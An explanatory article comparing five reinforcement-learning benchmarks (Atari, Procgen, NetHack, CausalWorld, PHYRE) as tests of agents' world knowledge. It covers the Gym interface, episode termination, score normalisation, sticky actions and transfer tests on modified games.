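# Atari, Procgen, NetHack, CausalWorld and PHYRE as tests of an agent's world knowledge

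## What an interactive benchmark is and what its score can show

An interactive benchmark is a test in which an agent acts in a simulated world and receives a score for what happens there. The agent may be a neural network, a hand-written script, a language model or a person at a keyboard. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next, whereas exam questions stay the same whatever the test-taker answers. Most of these benchmarks grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers also use them to argue about whether a program that plays well has learned how the simulated world works.

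Five widely cited benchmarks range from video games to simulated robotics and physics puzzles. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement-learning problems, usually with the change in the game's score as the reward. Procgen, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), is a suite of 16 arcade-style games with generated levels, so a tester can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) is built on NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played and takes expert players tens of thousands of turns to win. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a three-fingered robot that builds shapes out of blocks, and lets the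 tester change single properties of that world, such as the mass of a block. *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) consists of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the agent places one or two balls and the simulation then runs. An agent that needs fewer attempts gets a higher score.

### One episode

All five benchmarks share a loop of observation, action and reward, which is easiest to follow in a smaller example. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard software for such environments, uses CartPole in its *Basic Usage* guide. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it.

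An episode is one run from start to finish. It begins with a reset, which puts the cart and pole in a starting position and gives the agent four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle is changing. The agent picks an action, 0 to push the cart left or 1 to push it right. The simulation advances one step, and the agent receives four new numbers and a reward of 1. This repeats until the pole tips too far or 500 steps have passed.

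An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, so a run of 23 steps has a return of 23, and no run can have a return above 500. An agent that pushes at random soon drops the pole.

### The model behind the loop

The standard mathematical model of such an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. "Partially observable" means that the agent may see less than the full state. The console's memory holds the state of an Atari game, but by default the agent receives only one screen image at a time, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. A single image of a tennis game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the agent has to remember earlier images. CartPole's observation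 includes the whole state, but if the two velocities were removed, the agent would face the same difficulty.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) writes a POMDP as seven parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, μ), and matches them to the two calls a program makes to use an environment, `reset` and `step`.

| Part | Meaning | In CartPole | In the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | all combinations of the four numbers | internal to the environment |
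| A | the possible actions | push left, push right | the action space |
| T | the transition function: how likely each next state is, given a state and an action | the physics of cart and pole | computed in `step` |
| R | the reward for moving from one state to another by an action | 1 for each step | computed in `step` |
| Ω | the possible observations | the ranges of the four numbers | the observation space |
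| O | the observation function: what the agent receives in a given state | passes the four numbers on unchanged | computed in `reset` and `step` |
| μ | the distribution of starting states | small random values near zero | sampled in `reset` |

Calling `reset` draws a starting state s from μ and returns an observation from O(s). Calling `step` with an action a draws the next state s′ from T(s, a), then returns an observation from O(s′) together with the reward R(s, a, s′). The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards over an episode.

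T and O describe the world. R describes a task that somebody has set in it. One could reward the cart for reaching the left edge of the track, and the physics would be exactly as before. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, accordingly define their environments as POMDPs without any reward at all. (They also swap two letters, writing O for the set of observations and Ω for the observation function.)

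The end of an episode has no place among the seven parts, and this gap has caused real errors. An episode may end because of the state, as when the pole falls, which Gymnasium calls termination. It may also end because the clock ran out, which Gymnasium calls truncation. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come from it. DQN, the deep Q-network known for learning Atari games, updates its estimate toward

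reward + γ × (highest estimated value of any action in the next state),

where γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. After a termination the second term has to be zero, since nothing more can follow. After a truncation it has to stay, because the pole was still standing at step 500 and would have gone on earning. Early versions of the interface returned a single flag, `done`, for both cases, with the reason tucked away in a side channel, and many programmers treated the two alike. When the developers looked up the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022, only one handled the difference correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. They then split the flag in two. Anyone comparing an older score with a newer one should bear in mind that part of the gap may come from this bug.

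### What Gym standardised

The two calls come from Gym, a toolkit that Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) presented in *OpenAI Gym* as a common interface for test problems that had each come with their own software. Gymnasium is its maintained successor. *Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026), a library that registers 333 environments, still models its interface on Gymnasium's.

Gym fixes the form of the environment but leaves the design of the agent to the user. Brockman and colleagues wanted users to be free to write an agent that learns after every step, or one that collects a batch of experience first and learns from it later. Later developers rejected a proposal for `step` to return the discount factor γ, even though it would also have solved the problem with `done`, partly because a discount factor belongs to the method of solving a task. Because users can design the agent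 freely, one environment can test both a neural network and a scripted player, but a score alone doesn't show what the agent knew before the test.

Brockman and colleagues also wanted results to include the speed of learning, or sample complexity, as well as the final return. They suggest counting the episodes an agent needs before its average return passes a threshold, such as 90% of what a heavily trained agent can reach. In CartPole, where such an agent can reach 500, the threshold would be 450. If two agents both end up at 500, one after 200 episodes and the other after 20,000, a table of final returns would show them as equal. Their reason for including learning speed was that people can raise the final return by using more computing power, which turns the comparison into one of computing power. They acknowledge that the threshold is ad hoc. The count also starts at the first episode,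 so it leaves out whatever a pretrained model learned beforehand.

A score is hard to use without the environment's version number. Any change to an environment's behaviour has to come with a new number, as when CartPole-v0 became CartPole-v1, because results from before and after the change are not comparable. Some changes affect the reward itself. In older versions of the simulated robots that run on the MuJoCo physics engine, the penalty for contact forces was always 0, and robots received a bonus for a "healthy" posture on every step, even when their posture was not healthy. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists both as fixed in version 5, so the same movements can earn a different return depending on the version. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* for April 2026 record a fourth version of Taxi, a small grid-world task, because its option for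 rainy weather had not worked as documented.

In ordinary machine learning, an organiser can test generalisation by hiding the correct answers to a test set. The equivalent in reinforcement learning would be to run every contestant's code on a collection of unseen environments, which Brockman and colleagues thought would take too much computation. They instead asked users to publish their code and a write-up, so that others could judge whether an algorithm had "overfit" to the tasks, for instance through parameter tuning.

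Peer review of this kind can catch a suspiciously well-tuned algorithm, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a trained agent has memorised its environment. Cobbe and colleagues found that training scores on Procgen games gave "an illusion of meaningful progress" when the levels always came in the same order. The agents became competent on the first several levels of most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

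### Four separate questions

People often call a benchmark "gym-like", and they mean one of two unrelated things. A benchmark is gym-compatible if a program can use it through `reset` and `step`. It is reward-scored if the agent receives an explicit reward in the environment where it learns and the tester judges the agent by that reward. Warrier and colleagues have the second meaning in mind when they criticise "gym-like" benchmarks for measuring success at a task instead of the quality of what the agent has learned about its world. Their own benchmark, AutumnBench, has what they call a Gym-like interface, but its agents explore without any reward. PHYRE, by contrast, gives the agent a reward of success or failure after each attempt, but its package page directs users to PHYRE's own interface.

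Compatibility can also be partial. CausalWorld's *Getting Started* guide states that all its environments work with the OpenAI Gym interface, and its example unpacks four values from `step`, including the older `done` flag. Gymnasium's `step` returns five values, so code written for one interface fails on the other without a converter, such as the one the Farama Foundation provides.

A benchmark is representation-agnostic if it scores only behaviour, without inspecting the agent's internals or requiring its knowledge in a set form, such as a causal graph or a predicted image. This is separate from observation format, which is the form of the input the agent receives, such as pixels, text or a list of object properties. In CausalWorld, the tester can give the agent either a structured list of positions and velocities or six camera images, three of the present scene and three of the goal. The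 score in both cases is the share of the goal shape that the blocks fill, so the benchmark is representation-agnostic with either format. A test that showed the agent pixels and required it to predict the next frame in pixels would not be representation-agnostic, because it would require the agent's knowledge in a set form.

A tester has to find out which calls the software uses, whether reward drives both the learning and the score, what the scorer looks at, and what the agent sees. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Warrier and colleagues' comparison of published benchmarks classes Atari, Procgen, NetHack, CausalWorld and PHYRE all as representation-agnostic and as training with reward, though they differ in interface and in what they show the agent. Confusing the questions leads to bad inferences, for example that moving a benchmark to Gymnasium's interface makes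 it a test of reward-seeking, or that an agent given structured data has had to show its knowledge in structured form.

### Knowing a world and being good at a task

A world model is whatever an agent has learned that lets it predict how an environment behaves. It can take any internal form, such as an explicit simulator or a pattern in the weights of a neural network. It may contain environment knowledge, which is knowledge of the rules of one environment. It may also contain general world knowledge, such as how falling objects behave, which carries over to environments the agent has not met. Skill at a task is distinct from both kinds of knowledge and means having a policy that earns a high return under one reward function.

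Warrier and colleagues use the example of someone who cooks regularly in their own kitchen, which can be extended to cover all of these. Knowing which drawer holds the knives is environment knowledge. Knowing that a covered pot giving off a lot of steam is hot inside is general knowledge, which applies in any kitchen. A person could also learn to make one dish by following a fixed series of movements, with very little of either kind of knowledge.

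For example, a fixed rule in CartPole can keep the pole up for hundreds of steps by pushing the cart toward the side where the pole is leaning and falling. The rule does not predict where the pole will be. Whoever wrote it understood something about poles, but the rule could not be used to answer other questions about the cart, such as how long it would take to reach the edge of the track. Its return would look the same as that of an agent with an accurate model of the physics.

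Warrier and colleagues argue that a high score may come from a memorised policy, which is the main complaint against reward-scored benchmarks. They also accept that an agent may learn the structure of its environment while pursuing reward, as a cook might learn that one burner is more efficient because meals cook faster on it. Since a high return is compatible with both, it is good evidence of skill at that task in that version of the environment, but weak evidence of anything further.

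A single game can require both general knowledge and knowledge specific to that game. Küttler and colleagues describe a stretch of NetHack where the hero has to cross water to get past Medusa. A newcomer could guess from ordinary life that water rusts metal armour. Greasing the armour stops a kraken from grabbing the hero, which is a fact specific to NetHack. Players have recorded thousands of such facts in a public wiki and in guides that Küttler and colleagues suggest as material for agents that learn from language. A language model may well have been trained on them, so if it plays well, its score will not show whether it worked out the rules by playing or already knew them.

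## Comparing the five benchmarks before choosing one

The five benchmarks have separate papers and software, and their developers describe similar features in different words. The table below compares all five using the same questions.

| | Atari | Procgen | NetHack | CausalWorld | PHYRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does chance affect what happens? | Only if sticky actions are on | Not within a given level | Yes | Mainly through values the tester redraws, such as block mass | No |
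| What can the agent not see? | Motion, in a single image | Motion, in a single image | Unexplored rooms, secret doors, the identity of many items | Masses and friction | Very little |
| Decisions per episode | Many | Many | Tens of thousands in a successful game | Many, within 10 seconds per block | One |
| Gym calls? | Yes | Yes, but no early resets | Yes | Yes, in an older form | No, it has its own interface |
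| Reward during learning | Change in the game's score | The game's own reward | Depends on the task, such as gold collected | Share of the goal shape filled, often with extra guidance | Success or failure of each attempt |
| Main things a tester can change | The game, sticky actions | The set of levels, their difficulty, the graphics | The dungeon, the hero, the task, the allowed actions | Gravity, friction, masses, sizes, colours, goal shapes | The puzzles, and whether the agent places one ball or two |
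| What the agent hands in | A joystick move at each step | One of 15 actions at each step | One of 93 commands at each step | Nine numbers at each step, which control the robot's fingers | The position and size of one or two balls |

With sticky actions, which are on by default in current versions of the Atari software, the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. As the bottom row shows, all five benchmarks are representation-agnostic because the agent submits only moves, commands or ball placements, never a prediction or a description of the world.

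### Differences between the interfaces

Four of the five are gym-compatible, but a program written for one will not always run on another. A short example in OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) creates a game with `gym.make` and plays it through `reset` and `step`. But the Gym version is a wrapper around a different interface, gym3, and according to Procgen's README it does not allow early calls to `reset`, so an agent cannot abandon an episode halfway and start again. This makes no difference to ordinary training, but it would hinder an agent that explores by trying one thing, resetting and trying another.

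*Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments (Gymnasium port)*, a version of Procgen for the newer Gymnasium interface, sets the number of levels to 0 by default, which means an unlimited supply. A tester who keeps this default trains the agent on the full range of levels and has none held out for testing.

CausalWorld adds a `do_intervention` call, which changes a property of the world and returns a new observation. Code that uses only `reset` and `step` will run, but it won't use the feature that distinguishes CausalWorld from the other four.

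PHYRE has no Gym calls, but a tester could write a converter fairly easily. `reset` would return the picture of the puzzle, `step` would accept a ball and return success or failure, and every episode would end after one step. If the agent takes an invalid action by placing a ball so that it overlaps another object, Bakhtin and colleagues give no reward and do not count the attempt. A converter that did count it would lower the agent's score for a reason unrelated to physics.

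### Chance, hidden information and single decisions

Warrier and colleagues compare benchmarks in a table published with WorldTest, their protocol for letting an agent explore without reward and testing it afterwards. They class Procgen as a deterministic POMDP and the other four as plain POMDPs, the most general type in their scheme. The general label fits any environment in the scheme, but it leaves out some differences that a tester needs to know.

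Atari's transitions are deterministic when sticky actions are off. Küttler and colleagues describe how an exploration method called Go-Explore exploited this in *Montezuma's Revenge* by memorising sequences of actions that led back to places it had already reached, then exploring onward from there. This works only if the same actions always have the same result, so a report of an Atari score should state, among other things, whether sticky actions were on. Procgen's transitions are deterministic too, but a memorised sequence is useful only on the level where the agent learned it.

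PHYRE is also fully deterministic, and Bakhtin and colleagues liken it to a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. A contextual bandit is a POMDP with one-step episodes, so the two descriptions are compatible. But someone who reads only "POMDP" may expect a test of memory or of planning over many steps, and PHYRE tests neither within an attempt. Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, count the single action as a strength, because a tester can examine how well an agent predicts physical events without also needing it to explore well. Bakhtin and colleagues add that a single action avoids the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many actions earned the reward. *I-PHYRE* (2023) treats the single action as a gap and introduces puzzles that require several interventions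 in the right order and at the right moment.

The bandit comparison is not exact either, because the agent makes a sequence of decisions across attempts, though only one per attempt. It may try a puzzle up to 100 times, and after a failure it can look at images of that attempt before trying again.

PHYRE's own paper is less clear about how much the benchmark hides. Bakhtin and colleagues withhold the objects' exact positions, masses and velocities and show the agent only a coarse image, 256 cells square. Yet they also contrast PHYRE with robot simulations in which the world is "not fully observed". The image leaves out very little. According to *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020), a ball's radius determines its mass, so an agent can work out a ball's mass from its size. The rounding to whole cells could still matter, because a small shift of the ball can turn a failure into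 a solution. To limit this, Bakhtin and colleagues made sure that every puzzle has at least one solution that still works when the ball moves by half a cell in any direction.

In CausalWorld the agent does lack information. Melnik and colleagues separate properties that are visible in one image, such as size, from properties that show up only when objects interact, as mass usually does. They find none of the second kind in PHYRE. CausalWorld has them because the tester sets a block's mass separately from its size. Two blocks can look identical but weigh different amounts, and the robot can find this out only by pushing them.

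### Reward in the WorldTest comparison

Warrier and colleagues judge each benchmark on three further points, one of which changed between versions of the paper. The ICML 2026 version replaces the October 2025 column "Not Gym-like" with "Rewardless Training". Both versions mark all five benchmarks as representation-agnostic, so the paper does not support the claim that Atari or NetHack restricts the form of an agent's answer. All five fall short on rewardless training, and Warrier and colleagues also mark Atari, NetHack and CausalWorld as having no modified test environment.

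The new heading is an improvement, because it names the feature the authors care about and nobody will read it as a remark about software. (The text of the newer version still calls the reward-scored group "gym-like".)

The paper's table marks CausalWorld as representation-agnostic, but the related work section also cites CausalWorld among approaches that require a predefined output format. The table is right, because CausalWorld (Ahmed et al.) scores how much of the goal shape the blocks fill.

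A cross for rewardless training describes how people normally use a benchmark, but a tester can often train an agent without reward anyway. `step` returns the reward as a separate value, which a training program can discard. In Atari, this would not fully hide the reward, because the score usually appears on the screen. In PHYRE, the agent has unlimited access to the simulator during training and may use it to learn what happens after a ball drops, whether or not the ball solves the puzzle. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* reports the accuracy of an agent's predictions regardless of success. The five are still not reward-free tests, because the final score depends on a task that someone has set, but a tester who wants reward-free exploration could build on them.

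### New levels and changed rules

The last column of the comparison shows whether a benchmark has a "modified test environment". Warrier and colleagues put yes for Procgen and PHYRE and no for Atari, NetHack and CausalWorld. Several of these entries seem to conflict with the benchmarks' own papers.

NetHack generates its dungeons from a seed, a number that fixes the game's random choices. Küttler and colleagues ask researchers to report the average score over 1000 episodes on unseen seeds. They also trained agents on limited sets of seeds and tested them on 100 held-out ones, following Cobbe and colleagues' method for Procgen. Agents trained on few seeds did much worse on the held-out ones, but the gap was narrow at about 1000 training seeds. NetHack seems to deserve the same credit as Procgen for this experiment.

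In CausalWorld, Ahmed and colleagues define two separate ranges, A and B, for each property of the world. Gravity lies between 7 and 10 metres per second squared in range A, which includes the Earth's 9.8, and between 4 and 7 in range B. Floor friction runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in A and from 0.6 to 0.8 in B. A tester can train an agent on range A and test it on range B, for every property at once or for a single one.

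PHYRE's hardest test uses kinds of puzzle that the agent has never seen, but Bakhtin and colleagues point out that every puzzle obeys the same physics.

"Modified" can refer to new levels or changed rules, and the parts of a POMDP help to separate the two. The layout of a level is part of the game's state, so a level generator corresponds to μ, the distribution of starting states. Testing on held-out levels gives the agent new starting states but leaves the transition function T unchanged, while changing the rules, for example by weakening gravity, alters T. Procgen's option to replace the drawn backgrounds with plain black alters the observation function O, and a new goal shape in CausalWorld alters the reward R.

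New levels and changed rules would affect an agent with a perfect model of its training environment differently. On a new Procgen level, its predictions would still be correct, because walls and enemies behave as they did before. In CausalWorld with gravity halved, it would be wrong about how fast blocks fall until it noticed the change.

The boundary between new starting states and new physics depends partly on how the state is defined. If the hidden state includes gravity as a number that stays constant during an episode, then a test with weaker gravity is formally a test with new starting states. The two still differ in practice, because an agent can see much of a level's layout on the screen but has to watch something fall to find out how strong gravity is.

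Applying both meanings to the five benchmarks gives the following.

| | Marked as modified by Warrier and colleagues | New levels or starting states at test | Changed rules at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | No | Not in the standard set-up | No |
| Procgen | Yes | Yes | No |
| NetHack | No | Yes | No |
| CausalWorld | No | Yes | Yes |
| PHYRE | Yes | Yes | No |

If "modified" means new levels, the marks for NetHack and CausalWorld are wrong. If it means changed rules, the marks for Procgen, PHYRE and CausalWorld are wrong. No single meaning fits the whole column, and CausalWorld should be marked yes under both.

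Warrier and colleagues' definitions suggest that a test should change the environment's rules. They describe a test environment as one made by modifying parts of the original, such as its transitions, observations or actions. Their version of a POMDP has no distribution of starting states, so a held-out level doesn't clearly fit unless each level counts as a separate environment.

Perhaps they were recording how researchers usually run each benchmark. Küttler and colleagues' main NetHack results do come from training in which the dungeon changes after every episode, with no separate test. CausalWorld also lets a tester make the training and test ranges identical, which Ahmed and colleagues note is the usual practice in reinforcement learning. But Procgen allows this too, and Cobbe and colleagues train and test on the full range of levels when they measure how quickly agents learn. A rule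 based on common practice would therefore make Procgen's mark doubtful as well.

Researchers also use tables like this one to argue for the benchmark they have just built. In Warrier and colleagues' table, AutumnBench is the only interactive benchmark that meets all three criteria. Ahmed and colleagues compared benchmarks on ten different criteria, including whether the tester can intervene on single variables and whether the robot exists in the real world, and only CausalWorld meets all ten. Both sets of criteria are reasonable, but testers should start from the question they want to answer and check the relevant cells in the original papers.

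### What each kind of test can show

Held-out levels and changed rules test different things. An agent that does well on its training levels and badly on new ones has probably learned those levels rather than the game. Failure under changed rules is harder to interpret. An agent that knows exactly how a block slides at one level of friction may push too hard when the floor becomes slippery, a mistake that comes from accurate knowledge of the old conditions. Changed rules test whether the agent can either notice a change and adjust or act in a way that works across many conditions.

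Success under changed rules is ambiguous for a similar reason. Ahmed and colleagues do not give the agent the values of the properties they vary, so its policy has to work without them. A robot that keeps its fingers on the block and keeps correcting its course might cope with a heavier block without estimating its weight. The test would show that the policy is robust, which may be all that an engineer needs, but not that the agent had a model of mass.

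It also matters which part of the environment changes. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on a single pushing task coped with new starting positions for the block but not with new goal positions. A report that such an agent "generalises" or "fails to generalise" would be wrong unless it stated what the tester had changed.

### Matching a benchmark to a question

Atari suits a tester who wants to compare a learning algorithm with a long record of earlier results across varied games, but it is a poor test of transfer. Cobbe and colleagues object that agents keep meeting nearly identical states within a game. Testing an agent on a different game doesn't solve the problem because, as Ahmed and colleagues note, it is unclear how similar any two Atari games are. If a skill fails to carry over, the tester cannot tell whether the agent learned too narrowly or the games had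 nothing in common.

Procgen is the most direct of the five tests of whether an agent has learned a game or only the levels it trained on. All 16 games share the same 15 actions and image size, so one training program can run every game. Cobbe and colleagues designed the standard versions to need little memory, so testing memory requires the special variants that some of the games offer.

NetHack is the better choice for testing how an agent handles chance, long exploration and a large number of rules. Testers can use new dungeons and heroes, but Küttler and colleagues deliberately left the game's rules unchanged. An earlier environment, gym_nethack, removed features such as boulders, traps and locked doors, and they criticised it for simplifying the game and tying researchers to one version of NetHack. Testing an agent on changed rules would require similar alterations, with the same drawbacks.

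CausalWorld is the only one of the five built to change the rules between training and test, so it suits questions such as whether a robot that learned on a rough floor can work on a smooth one. The tester first needs an agent that can do the original task, because a low score on the smooth floor means little if the score on the rough floor was also low. Such an agent is not easy to get, and none of Ahmed and colleagues' agents learned to stack two blocks.

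PHYRE is suited to testing whether an agent can predict the result of one physical event in an arrangement it has not seen. The tester should use the setting with entirely new types of puzzle, since agents do far better on new puzzles of familiar types. Because the agent acts once and then only watches, a PHYRE score doesn't measure whether it could correct a mistake while the objects are moving.

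## Atari: scoring an agent on a fixed set of games

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) connects a learning program to Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console. Stella runs the original games at 60 frames per second of play. The agent receives the screen as pixels and responds with one of 18 actions: the nine joystick positions, including the centre, each with or without the fire button.

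Bellemare and colleagues offered the ALE as a way to measure general competence. A programmer who knows chess can write a strong chess program that is useless at every other game, but an algorithm that learns to play dozens of games well, with the same settings and no prior information about any of them, must have a more general ability to learn. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) adds that an independent party developed the games, so researchers cannot have shaped the tasks to suit their own algorithms.

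This argument is about the learning algorithm. Researchers usually train a new network on each game, so a paper with results for 57 games usually describes 57 agents, each trained on only one game. Bellemare and colleagues also tried to prevent tuning to the whole collection by choosing an algorithm's settings on five games and then running it unchanged on the others. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers applied this split inconsistently and that some tuned settings separately for each game.

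### Choices before training begins

Researchers commonly train an agent for 200 million frames, about 38 days of non-stop play. A smaller test, Atari 100K, allows only 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play per game. Scores from the two tests are not comparable.

Most testers also use frame skipping, which repeats each chosen action for several frames, usually four. The agent then makes 15 decisions per second instead of 60, which speeds up training and makes the game easier to learn. 200 million frames then contain 50 million decisions, and a paper that counts "steps" may mean either frames or decisions. Machado and colleagues recommend counting the skipped frames too.

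The agent usually receives the last four images together, so it can see which way objects are moving. Many testers also merge pairs of successive frames, because some games draw an object only on every other frame. The slow fade of 1970s television screens hid the gaps.

Researchers must also choose when an episode ends. Many games give the player several lives, and some researchers end a training episode whenever the agent loses one, hoping it will learn to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues recommend waiting until the game is over, because the life counter is game-specific information and it is doubtful that using it helps.

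DQN's training also replaced every reward with +1, 0 or −1, so that the same settings would work across games with very different point scales. An agent trained this way cannot learn that one target is worth 1,000 points and another only 10, although it is evaluated on points.

A tester must also decide when to measure the score. Some papers report the best score an agent reached at any time in training, which overstates how well unstable algorithms perform. In *Centipede*, one algorithm reached a high score early, but its score then fell. Machado and colleagues instead average the scores from the last 100 training episodes before the agent reaches 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. They also repeat training several times, whereas the original DQN results came from a single run.

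The list of games can vary. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the standard set of 57 games except *Surround*, which its version of the software does not include.

### The human-normalised score

Twenty points is a large gain in *Pong* and almost nothing in *Star Gunner*, where good agents score tens of thousands. To combine games, researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score (HNS). Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, write it as

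HNS = (A − R) / |H − R|,

where A is the agent's average score, R is the average score of an agent that acts at random, and H is the score of a human expert. A result of 0 means that the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means that it matches the human.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores for *Breakout* as 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a professional player. Blüml and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and these scored 391. The normalised score is (391 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 389.3 / 28.8, or about 13.5. The table applies the same calculation to seven more of their PPO results.

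| Game | Random | Human | PPO | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 391 | 13.5 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 99 | 8.2 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 13,525 | 4.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 31 | 1.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 7,225 | 1.0 |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 1,052 | 0.6 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 1,836 | 0.04 |

The mean of the eight scores is 3.8 and the median is 1.1. *Breakout* alone accounts for almost half of the mean. A perfect *Pong* score of 21 would give only 1.2, so improvement there can hardly affect the mean. The median would stay at 1.1 even if the agent had learned nothing on *Amidar* and *Seaquest*. Blüml and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For this table it is 1.9. An algorithm's developer could truthfully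 report any of the three figures, so a reader should check which one a paper uses and look for the scores of individual games.

### Memorised sequences and sticky actions

The original ALE had no sticky actions, and games always began in the same state. Machado and colleagues use an algorithm called the Brute to show how well an agent can score by memorising moves. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the reward each one earned. It then replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one. Under an earlier testing protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

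Their remedy was sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. If the agent chooses an action every four frames, the emulator ignores the new choice for all four frames only once in 256 decisions on average (0.25 to the fourth power). A player who watches the screen can correct for these short delays, but a memorised sequence of actions soon stops matching the game.

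Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

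Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. Adding them barely changed DQN's scores but left the Brute far behind on every game.

Other ways of adding randomness are less effective than sticky actions or do more damage. Some testers start each episode with a random number of idle frames, but the game is deterministic afterwards, so methods like the Brute still do well. In *Freeway* the idle frames have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can ruin good play in *Q\*bert*, where a single wrong jump may send the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can probably cancel a move before reaching the edge.

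### Testing on another mode of the same game

DQN's steady scores show that it was responding to the screen, but not to which details. An agent can rely on details that hold only in the version of the game it trained on. To find out whether it does, a tester has to change the game after training.

The Atari console had switches that changed a game's mode and difficulty, and Machado and colleagues added these settings to the ALE. In current versions, a tester can select them when creating the environment, for example with `gym.make("ALE/Freeway-v5", mode=1, difficulty=0)`. The standard set-up keeps each game's rules fixed, but these settings vary them, with 414 combinations of mode and difficulty across 48 games.

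In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, then tested it on other modes without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on each of those modes.

| Game and change | Default mode | Changed mode | Trained from scratch on the changed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
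| Freeway: cars speed up and slow down | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: buses, faster and heavier traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: shields move sideways | 699 | 259 | 754 |

The last column matters because some of the changed modes are harder. In *Freeway* with buses, the score fell from 31.4 to 0.2, but an agent trained on that mode reached only 4.8. The first row is better evidence that DQN had learned something too narrow. The game looks the same and a new agent learns it almost as well as the default, yet the transferred agent got only about half the score.

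Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agent at intervals during training. In two of the three changed *Freeway* modes, its score rose and then fell, while its score on the default mode kept improving as the agent adapted more and more to that mode.

The agent's earlier training was still of some use. Farebrother and colleagues trained an agent with regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, and then continued training it on the *Freeway* mode with buses. It scored 25.4 after 50 million more frames, while an agent trained from scratch scored 7.5 after 100 million.

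### Making the game easier

An agent may fail on a harder version of a game because of the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues avoided this problem by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs, and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They tested agents on the variations without further training, after the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The table gives scores on the original and modified games for DQN, PPO and IMPALA, an algorithm whose agent uses a more complex network.

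| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
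| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The opponent's paddle explains the *Pong* result. It follows the ball up and down, so its position reliably indicates the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents learn to rely on the paddle, although images of what influences their decisions also highlight the ball. Once the opponent stops moving, its paddle no longer indicates the ball's height. The agents had learned something true about how the opponent behaves in the training game, but little about how the ball moves.

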